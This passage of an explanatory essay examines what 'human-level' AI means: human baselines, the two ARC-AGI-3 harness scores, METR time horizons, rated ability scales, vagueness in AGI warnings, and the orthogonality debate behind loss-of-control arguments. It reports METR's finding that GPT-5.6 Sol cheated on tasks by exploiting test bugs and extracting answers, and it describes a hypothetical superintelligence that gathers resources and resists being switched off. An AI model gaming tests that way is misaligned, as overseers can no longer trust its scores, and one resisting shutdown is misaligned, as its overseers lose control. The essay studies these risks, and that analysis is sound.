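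The exact percentages are uncertain because a single reviewer judged most of the articles, and where two did, their agreement was only moderate. An article can also omit evidence of validity and still present a good test, so the review is better evidence of researchers' habits than of how many benchmarks are misleading. The most relevant finding for claims about human level is that only 32 per cent of the articles compared their results with a human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same test. Without that baseline, a model's score cannot show how close it is to people.

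### The people in the baseline

A human baseline measures performance, so it depends on who took part and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024) reports people's average scores on the first set of Chollet's ARC puzzles, but warns that they show only "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at a given rate of pay. A bonus for correct answers, a tighter time limit or a broader sample might have changed the average. *H-ARC* treats whether any human could solve the puzzles in principle as a separate question, which is about competence and should have a more lasting answer.

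Small samples also make comparisons between people and machines uncertain. If a developer asks eight experts to attempt a task and six succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the experts' true success rate runs from about 35 to 97 per cent. A model that succeeds 85 per cent of the time could be much better than such experts or somewhat worse.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under it, when people are tested for comparison with a model, developers should state how many took part, how they were qualified and recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

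Some critics score machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For example, someone who concludes that a model can't do research because it sometimes misremembers a reference may be assuming that human researchers never do. Measuring how well people perform on the same test prevents this mistake, as long as the critic meant to compare the model with ordinary people.

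### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A test harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. In September 2026, the choice of harness greatly affected the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of tests that Chollet began. The test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

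ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the organisation that runs the test, gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. ARC Prize published both sets of scores on the same day:

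| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra did far better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of a previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so part of the apparent progress was due to a change in test conditions.

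OpenAI had complained about the official harness that July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the claim that memory was a serious obstacle.

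Neither harness reproduces the conditions of the human test. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who remembered why they had made their previous moves. The Provider Adapter is much closer to the human test in that respect. But the participants had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could keep written notes in the Standard harness. A fair human equivalent of the Standard harness would be a relay of strangers, each of whom makes one move and leaves notes for the next. If such a relay scored about 60 per cent, Astra's 62.7 per cent would look like human-level performance under the same handicap. The relay would apply Firestone's method of giving people a machine's limitation, and it would be fairly cheap to run.

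ARC Prize's human baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among players who completed that level, so people who gave up or failed don't affect it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, which is a strong result against successful players. A typical person wouldn't necessarily get full marks, even though ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Astra's lower score of 62.7 is above that, but it comes from a different set of games, so the comparison is rough.

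Accounting for cost would change the comparison again. Human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, enough for almost 1,500 human attempts.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It now publishes both scores with labels. It says that Astra has surpassed human parity by its measure of action efficiency, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is more open-ended.

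This division is sensible, but the two scores aren't equally relevant to every claim about people. A user of Astra gets the model together with its memory features, so the higher score is the better guide to what the product can do in games of this kind. The lower score helps show how much of that performance depends on the surrounding software. The claim "Astra is human-level at ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness and which human standard is used.

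### Working time as a shared scale

Percentages on a test become useless for comparison once most systems get nearly everything right. One alternative is to measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) does this for software tasks and calls the result a time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model attempts each task, and METR works out the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

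The calculation fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half at t = h and 80 per cent at t = h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is the 80 per cent horizon. If h is 12 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is three hours when b is 1 and six hours when b is 2. It is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon because a model is more reliable at shorter tasks. Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon can differ considerably in reliability if their values of b differ.

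The appropriate figure depends on the purpose. An employer would need a success rate well above 50 per cent unless somebody could check the work cheaply. An attacker who can try a hundred times without being caught might accept 5 per cent. Whichever figure is used, the curve does not show how often people succeed at the same tasks, so a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model equals a person given 12 hours.

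METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much also depends on what counts as success. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

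| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The dispute is about construct validity. Counting cheating as success measures a model's ability to find weaknesses in the test environment rather than its ability to write the software. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide that the estimate is practically useless.

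METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. The cheating also matters in its own right, because somebody worried about loss of control would want to know how often a model breaks rules to reach a goal, and a time horizon doesn't measure that.

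Working time is an easy measure of difficulty to understand, but it depends on the worker. A programmer who wrote a piece of software may repair it in 20 minutes, while an equally skilled programmer who is new to the code may need a day. Time also combines different sources of difficulty. Ten simple additions take longer than one and leave more room for mistakes, but they require no new mathematical ability.

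### Rating the questions instead of the test-takers

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to separate these sources of difficulty. They rate each question on 18 scales by what it demands of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". For example, in a well-known psychological test, a child has to predict that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see anyone move it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

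The team used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they selected questions for which no other demand was higher than the one they were studying. They then plotted the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. A time horizon is the same kind of calculation, with working time in place of the level of demand.

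An ability score improves on an average mark because it doesn't change with the mix of questions. Llama answered 62 per cent of the selected science questions correctly. If an examiner added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, Llama's average would fall below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas the general factor can change whenever researchers add models to the sample.

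The scales also help explain failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. The average of its abilities is higher than the average demand, so an overall score would suggest that it should succeed. Zhou and colleagues report that demand ratings predict success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried. *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose small sets of questions that make testing cheaper.

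The method also addresses some problems of validity. The scale for unusual questions helps identify successes that may come from memory, since a model is less likely to have read an unusual question before. The scale for length separates long tasks from those that require more of a particular ability. But the method assumes that a question is equally demanding for people and machines. Counting the letters in a word is trivial for a person but has been surprisingly hard for language models, which process text in chunks of several letters. A low rating for quantitative reasoning would therefore be right for people but wrong for such models. Five human raters generally agreed with GPT-4o about the levels, but this shows only that they understood the scales in the same way, not that the questions are equally hard for people and machines.

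The study tested only language models, so the scales still need a human baseline before anyone can use them to show that a machine is human-level. In principle, researchers could get one simply by giving a sample of the questions to a stated group, such as practising accountants, and fitting the same curves. They would also need harder questions, because few in the present set reach level 5 or above, and newer models may get nearly all of them right. The questions are all text, so they can't measure abilities such as handling objects.

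With those additions, somebody could say that a model reaches level 4.5 for quantitative reasoning in a given harness and that the median accountant reaches level 4. Other researchers could check that exact claim about one ability, but it would not show that the model could do the accountant's whole job.

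## What vagueness does to an argument

If somebody claims that a model reaches level 4.5 for quantitative reasoning in a given harness and that the median accountant reaches level 4, there is little to argue about except the measurements. Public warnings about AI are rarely so exact. They use terms like "human-competitive", "human-level" and "AGI", and some critics think this is reason enough to dismiss them. Set out in steps, the sceptic's argument is:

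1. "Human-level AI" has no agreed meaning.
2. Nobody can test a claim if its main term has no agreed meaning.
3. A claim that nobody can test cannot justify costly action.
4. So warnings about human-level AI cannot justify costly action, such as a six-month pause in training.

Critics seldom state the whole argument, but they often make parts of it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that there is limited agreement about what AGI means and no clear way to measure it, and that some people consider it little more than a marketing term.

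The premise that the term has no agreed meaning is true. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. The other two premises are much weaker.

### Forecasts that failed without a definition

Melanie Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist who doubts that AGI is a coherent idea, recalls two early forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky gave examples, such as reading Shakespeare and greasing a car, but no definition. His forecast was still clearly wrong by 1978, because no machine came close to satisfying any sensible reading of his words. A vague claim can therefore be proved wrong if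 the facts are clear enough.

Mitchell's history also supports a better version of the sceptic's premise, which is that no result can count against a claim if its supporters may redefine its terms after seeing the results. When robots proved unable to fold laundry or fix plumbing, researchers narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks". But the fault here is changing the definition, and people can change a definition or leave it alone whether it is vague or exact.

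The premise about costly action is also too strong. A coastal town can reasonably build a sea wall against a flood that nobody can produce on demand. But it should not pay for protection against a danger described so loosely that no observation would count against the description, because that description gives no more reason to build a wall than to dig a ditch. The sceptic therefore has to show that claims about human-level AI are compatible with anything that might happen, and the term's lack of clear boundaries is not enough to show that.

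### One percentile at a time

Suppose researchers give a long set of office tasks to a large sample of adults and rank the adults by score. A system that matches the adult at the 99th percentile is surely human-level at these tasks. One percentile is a tiny difference, so a system that matches the adult at the 98th must be human-level too. After 98 such steps, a system counts as human-level even when it does worse than almost everybody. Starting from the bottom gives the opposite result. A system that only matches the adult at the first percentile is not human-level, and moving up one percentile can't change that, so repeating the step shows that a system at the 99th is not human-level either.

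Percentiles are not equal steps. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the 98th and 99th percentiles is about eleven times as large as the gap between the 50th and 51st. This leaves some room to object that a step is too large, but anyone making the argument can use smaller steps.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the classic version removes grains of sand one by one. They disagree about where it goes wrong. Some think a heap stops being a heap at an exact point that nobody can know. Others think statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false. Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* mentions an exception, Peter Unger, who once held that vague words such as "child" strictly speaking apply to nothing. A sceptic who rejects "human-level" merely because it has no exact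 boundary would, by the same reasoning, have to reject every law that protects children.

Most people respond more sensibly to vague words. Almost any substance is harmful in a large enough dose, so no natural line separates poisons from foods, but a death cap is poisonous and a slice of bread is not. No particular number of cars a minute makes traffic heavy, but a driver who hears of heavy traffic on the bridge can still leave early. A program that fails all the office tasks is clearly below human level, and one that outperforms every adult in the sample clearly is not.

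Clear cases don't help classify a borderline system, such as a model at the 99th percentile for writing software and the first for remembering a meeting from the previous week.

Some questions that look unanswerable have definite answers. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends. A test could also show whether a model matches the median accountant at checking a given set of invoices. That question may sound like a matter of words, but it is open because nobody has run the test.

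### Claims that hold wherever the line falls

Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, suggests a practical way to check an argument. A sharpening is an exact definition of a vague term that fits how competent speakers use it. "Tall", said of a man, might mean at least 180 centimetres, at least 190, or any minimum in between. On this theory, a statement is true if it holds on every sharpening, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. It is therefore true that a man of two metres is tall, but neither true nor false that a man of 185 centimetres is. It is still true that the shorter man is either tall or not tall, because that holds wherever the line falls.

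Critics object that the theory makes it true that some exact height separates tall men from the rest, because every way of making "tall" precise sets such a height, even though no particular height is the right one. That is awkward for a theory of truth, but it matters less in a practical check, because people don't have to draw the line before acting if the conclusion holds wherever they might reasonably draw it.

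The check depends on which ways of making "human-competitive intelligence" precise are reasonable. A reasonable definition should at least classify the clear cases correctly, which rules out any definition that includes pocket calculators.

The open letter's opening claim, that human-competitive systems "can pose" profound risks, is easy to accept because it requires only that some such system could do profound harm in some circumstances. That is believable of a system that writes as well as the median adult and costs almost nothing to run, and of one that outperforms the best experts at everything. But "can pose" is so weak that the same claim about computers with an internet connection is also easy to accept, and nobody would stop making computers because of it.

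To support a pause, the Future of Life Institute needs a stronger claim, for instance that such systems would probably cause profound harm if laboratories carried on as before. Whether that claim is true depends much more on how "human-competitive" is defined. The argument's factual claim, that the systems of 2023 were becoming human-competitive, must also be true under the same precise definition. The answers below are rough judgements, but the pattern does not depend on the details.

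| "Human-competitive" means | Would such systems probably cause profound harm? | Were the systems of 2023 close? |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the median adult at most short writing tasks | Doubtful | Yes, arguably |
| As good as the median practitioner at most non-physical tasks | More plausible | No, although some people expected them soon |
| Better and cheaper than workers at every task | More plausible still | No |

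A higher standard for "human-competitive" makes the warning more convincing but the description of AI systems in 2023 less so. The argument succeeds only if a single standard supports both, and the institute never chose one. Its best defence is the word "becoming". If systems were moving quickly from a lower standard towards a higher one, there was a case for acting before they reached it. But that case depends on a forecast of how fast they were moving, which a better definition of "human-competitive" would not provide.

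### Why ambiguity does more damage

When a vague term shifts slightly between two premises, the conclusion is usually only slightly wrong. When an ambiguous term changes meaning, the conclusion can be absurd, as in this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: no child should work, every person is somebody's child, so no one should work. "Child" means a young person in one premise and a son or daughter in the other. "Human-competitive" allows the same mistake, because a system can be able to take a person's job without having anything like a person's mind.

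Ambiguity is also harder to notice than vagueness. Someone who learns that Martha is a borderline case of "woman", because she is younger than she looks, becomes less sure that Martha is a woman, but learning that "bachelor" can also mean a young male seal doesn't make anyone less sure that bachelors are men. Similarly, two people who agree that AI is becoming human-competitive, but mean different things by it, have no reason to doubt what they meant, so they may never discover that they accepted different claims.

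Ambiguity is easier to fix than vagueness, because a speaker can say in one sentence which sense she means. She can announce a boundary for a vague word, but that doesn't reveal the true one, because the word never had an exact boundary. The institute could have removed most of the ambiguity in "human-competitive" with a footnote.

### Concepts that people go on disputing

Some disputes over a word continue even when each side knows that the others use it differently. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that such disputes need not be a sign of confusion. His examples include art and democracy, and he illustrated the idea with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points, no judges and no end of season. One team specialises in speed, others in direction or spin, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions.

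Gallie sets several conditions for such a concept. People must use it to credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and its standards must be open to unpredictable change. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word and have some understanding of their reasons.

Gallie then considers the objection that the teams may be playing different games, such as fast bowling and straight bowling, and that using the single word "champions" hides this. He answers that the dispute is genuine if all the teams developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, a team or tradition they all accept as a model of how to play. In that case, they disagree about which features of its play matter most.

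Aguilera Briones argues that AGI fits much of this description. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases change how people apply it, and the rival parties know that they disagree. He leaves open whether they share an exemplar, but the capable human adult is an obvious candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to ten of that adult's abilities, while Chollet focuses on how quickly the adult learns and OpenAI's Charter on the work people would pay the adult to do. Much like Gallie's bowlers, they emphasize different aspects of the same exemplar. The reported definition of AGI as an AI that earns $100 billion in profit isn't based on that exemplar at all. It looks more like a separate concept with the same name, so at least part of the dispute is ordinary ambiguity.

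If AGI is an essentially contested concept, better evidence about what systems can do will not end the argument. Aguilera Briones points to the 2023 dispute over a paper claiming that an early version of a leading model showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed about what the model did but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

Claims about AGI can still be meaningful when people define it differently. People who disagree about what democracy is can still agree that a country without elections or free speech is not a democracy. A claim about AGI can be checked against each rival definition, just as a claim that uses a vague term can be checked against each sharpening of its boundary.

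Aguilera Briones proposes five criteria for deciding whether a definition is fit for official verdicts about AGI. Could independent evaluators apply it and agree on the result? Does it require breadth, with no chance to adjust the range of tasks to suit a system? Does it state whether the system must act autonomously? Does it specify the standard of comparison? Do old results keep their meaning when somebody revises it? His scores for five approaches are:

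| Approach | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks | Partly | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partly | High | High | Partly | Partly |
| Ten cognitive abilities | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |

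He also records who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rules, but he keeps this separate from the scores. If a company profits from its own definition, that is a good reason to want an outside check, but it doesn't make the definition false.

The letter's phrase "human-competitive at general tasks" is closest to the first row and would score badly for the same reasons. But Aguilera Briones scores definitions only on their fitness for issuing public verdicts. He accepts that a definition meant to trigger precautions early could reasonably tolerate false alarms, so a low score is a worse fault in a contract or regulation than in a warning.

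### Dropping the term or replacing it

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues go further than asking for a better definition. They complain that "AGI" gives people the impression of a shared goal when there is none. Developers then decide the details, and outsiders may believe that a system has achieved one thing when it has achieved another. They accept that some contested concepts are useful, and give the example of privacy, where disagreement may help the concept adapt to new technology. One of the 15 colleagues, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, also co-wrote a paper that the open letter cites as evidence of risk.

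They also argue that a careful definition would not solve this. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial for almost any need, and the term carries cultural weight that a technical paper's definition cannot remove. People can associate it with utopia or catastrophe and use either to ask for more power and resources. This is a serious objection to the open letter, which cites systems that produce passable text and then asks whether nonhuman minds might replace humanity. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that definitions of AGI often present choices about values as technical matters.

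According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists would reject the idea that intelligence is a single measurable amount, which somebody could raise or lower like the volume of a radio. If they are right, a phrase like "a thousand times more intelligent than people" can't reasonably be made precise or tested. But "as good as the median practitioner at these forty tasks" doesn't assume a single scale. Her objection is therefore strongest against forecasts of runaway superintelligence and much weaker against comparisons that list their tasks.

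In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a remedy he called explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means replacing a more or less inexact concept with an exact one. The new concept has to be similar enough to the old one to serve in the relevant context, but should be more exact and more fruitful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity matters only for choosing between candidates that do equally well otherwise.

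"Drunk" is vague, so English drink-driving law replaces it with a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, which the police can measure. A surgeon deciding whether a patient is too drunk to consent to an operation needs a different test, even though the word is the same.

"Human-competitive" also needs different replacements for different purposes. Someone forecasting wages could use "does the median bookkeeper's work to the same standard at a lower cost". Someone worried about fraud could ask how many readers mistake a system's letters for letters from their bank, which does not require comparing its writing with a person's.

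An exact claim about bookkeeping changes the subject. The people who signed the letter were not worried about bookkeepers, and whatever made their warning persuasive doesn't carry over to the new claim. Every replacement therefore needs its own evidence, but that doesn't justify keeping the old term in an argument for costly action. If someone can't find an exact claim that both expresses the original worry and has evidence behind it, the original argument had a gap that the vague term made hard to see.

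Explication also addresses much of the case for dropping AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves recommend highly specific goals, and a new concept can have a new name without the old one's associations. But they object to AGI as a research goal, and giving up that goal would not make warnings about AGI unnecessary. As long as companies say they are building AGI, other people need a way to discuss what might happen if they succeed.

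### "AGI is decades away"

A sceptic who rejects warnings because their terms are unclear should hold reassurances to the same standard. "AGI is decades away" depends on the same undefined term, and it does not hold under every reasonable way of making that term precise. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a *Nature* commentary by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems already exist. On a stricter definition, such as the full automation of labour, the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed estimated a 50% chance by 2116. Aguilera Briones observes that people often use overlapping evidence to defend "it has arrived" and "it is decades away".

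The reassuring argument that AGI is decades away also depends on a second premise, that AI cannot do profound harm before AGI exists. If AGI means the automation of every job, it may well be decades away, but a system that falls far short of that could still help someone attack a power grid. If AGI means matching an average adult at most written tasks, the second premise is easier to believe, but the claim that AGI is decades away is probably already false. No single definition makes both premises convincing, which is the letter's problem in reverse.

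In one respect, vagueness weakens an assurance of safety more than it weakens a warning. A warning that something "can" go wrong needs only one realistic case, whereas an assurance that nothing will go wrong has to cover every realistic case. An engineer who says that a bridge will hold "heavy vehicles" must be right about every vehicle that a driver might reasonably call heavy. This difference disappears when the warning is strong. "Laboratories must pause or there will probably be a catastrophe" needs as much precision as "there is no danger for thirty years", because a mistake about either would have serious consequences.

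Even with an exact definition, "decades away" is still ambiguous unless it comes with a probability. In the AI Impacts survey, the date for a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20 years earlier than the date for a 50 per cent chance. A company planning its pensions might reasonably use the later date, but a government deciding when to have emergency plans ready would need the earlier one.

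## Risk arguments that depend on general intelligence

The best-known warning about advanced AI is that people could lose control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the central step in the argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

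Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers have mostly worried that this condition might not be met. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that great intelligence does not guarantee benign goals, and Russell compares people's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species.

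Put together, their argument has five premises, and "intelligence" does not mean the same in all of them:

| Premise | What "intelligence" has to mean | Must it exceed human ability? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build a machine more intelligent than themselves. | Skill at designing AI | Yes, at that one activity |
| 2. It will design a better machine, and so on, until there is a superintelligence. | Skill at designing AI at first, ability in virtually all domains by the end | Yes, by a wide margin at the end |
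| 3. A superintelligence could get its way against people. | Strategy, persuasion and whatever else wins conflicts | Yes, even when people act together |
| 4. It could have almost any final goal. | Skill at reaching goals | No |
| 5. Almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off. | Ability to foresee what would obstruct a goal | No |

If all five are true, people could lose control of a superintelligence unless its makers gave it suitable goals.

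A machine could be very good at speeding up the training of AI systems and very bad at negotiating. The premises connect easily only if one broad ability covers everything in the middle column, which is why people usually state the argument in terms of general intelligence. Good's definition guarantees this by requiring superiority at every intellectual activity, but his reasoning about the intelligence explosion uses only superiority at designing machines.

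### Gorillas and civilizations

Premise 3 rests largely on Russell's analogy. Humans are weaker than gorillas, yet the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. This shows that intelligence can outweigh strength, but it is only one case. People are also much more intelligent than rats and mosquitoes, and have failed for centuries to get rid of either. Gorillas also did not design humans, choose what humans would want or test early versions of them in a laboratory.

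Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human dominance rests on culture and cooperation as well as on individual intelligence. Someone alone in a forest, with no tools and nothing learned from other people, would be little threat to a gorilla. People destroy gorillas' habitat with chainsaws, roads and markets, which many people developed over many generations. A machine cleverer than any individual would therefore face a whole civilization, unlike humans when they threaten gorillas.

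The best reply is that the machine would start with much of human culture, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Its owner can also run thousands of copies that work together. Bostrom allowed for such groups when he counted collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds combine, as one of the forms superintelligence might take.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because the people facing the copies would have armies, courts, banks and AI systems of their own. But both the objection and the reply suggest that the cleverest individual is the wrong reference group for premise 3. A thousand copies of a system no better than an average office worker might be harder to control than one genius-level system, and a machine that outperformed every individual might still lose to a well-run government.

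### The charge of equivocation

Premises 3 and 4 have to be true of the same machine. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that they are not. They reduce the whole argument to two claims. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (The name comes from axes at right angles on a graph, where a position on one axis does not fix the position on the other.)

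According to Müller and Cannon, the claim about superintelligence requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They think each claim is true in its own sense of "intelligence". But no conclusion follows from combining the claims, because the word means something different in each.

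They then try each sense of "intelligence" in both places. If the word means general intelligence throughout, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life, and a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

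Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine would be dangerous enough if "intelligence" meant instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because their calculations are limited to the board. To become a danger, a Go program would have to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of such reasoning would not also notice that some things are more important than winning at Go. Any line between these two kinds of reasoning seems arbitrary to them.

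Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He uses the standard example of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current one.

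A machine built to make paperclips would change its own goal in exceptional cases. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy it unless it took up ecosystem preservation, and promise 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, since people can. Whether it would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends partly on whether the claim is true, because a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe falsehoods. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", the claim is false. If it means "reduces the world's pleasure", the machine can accept the claim and still have no reason to care.

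### Whether the gap closes

Häggström is right that the argument can use a single sense of "intelligence". "Instrumental" describes what an ability is for and "general" describes how many situations it covers, so a machine's intelligence can be both. Müller and Cannon's own example of instrumental intelligence is Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success in a wide range of environments.

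One of their examples also counts against their argument. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with an army commander, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The commander thinks much more broadly than the soldier, but she never asks whether the war is worth winning. All her thinking therefore serves a fixed goal, which the orthogonality thesis allows.

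The charge of equivocation therefore fails if "intelligence" means broad skill at reaching goals throughout the argument. The remaining dispute is whether the orthogonality thesis is true of machines with such skill. Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if three controversial doctrines were all true in the right form: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts that they are, but admits that his defence is slightly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

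Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the same dispute to David Hume, who held that a rational being could have any values, and Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume. He thinks designers can certainly build at least limited systems that keep goals separate from reasoning, but he does not find it obvious that every AI will work that way. Häggström's paperclip machine keeps them separate because Häggström describes it that way. Even if some machines would reconsider their goals, it is still reasonable to warn about machines that would not, provided developers might build them.

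Even a precise definition of "intelligence" would not show that a superintelligence would probably have dangerous goals. The orthogonality thesis states only that it could have them. Häggström concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk by counting any probability above zero as a risk. He puts the probability at about 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but for reasons he gives in a separate book. Showing that dangerous goals are likely requires evidence about the goals that developers' methods actually produce.

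Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. Anyone worried about that outcome can therefore agree with their whole criticism and still want precautions.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

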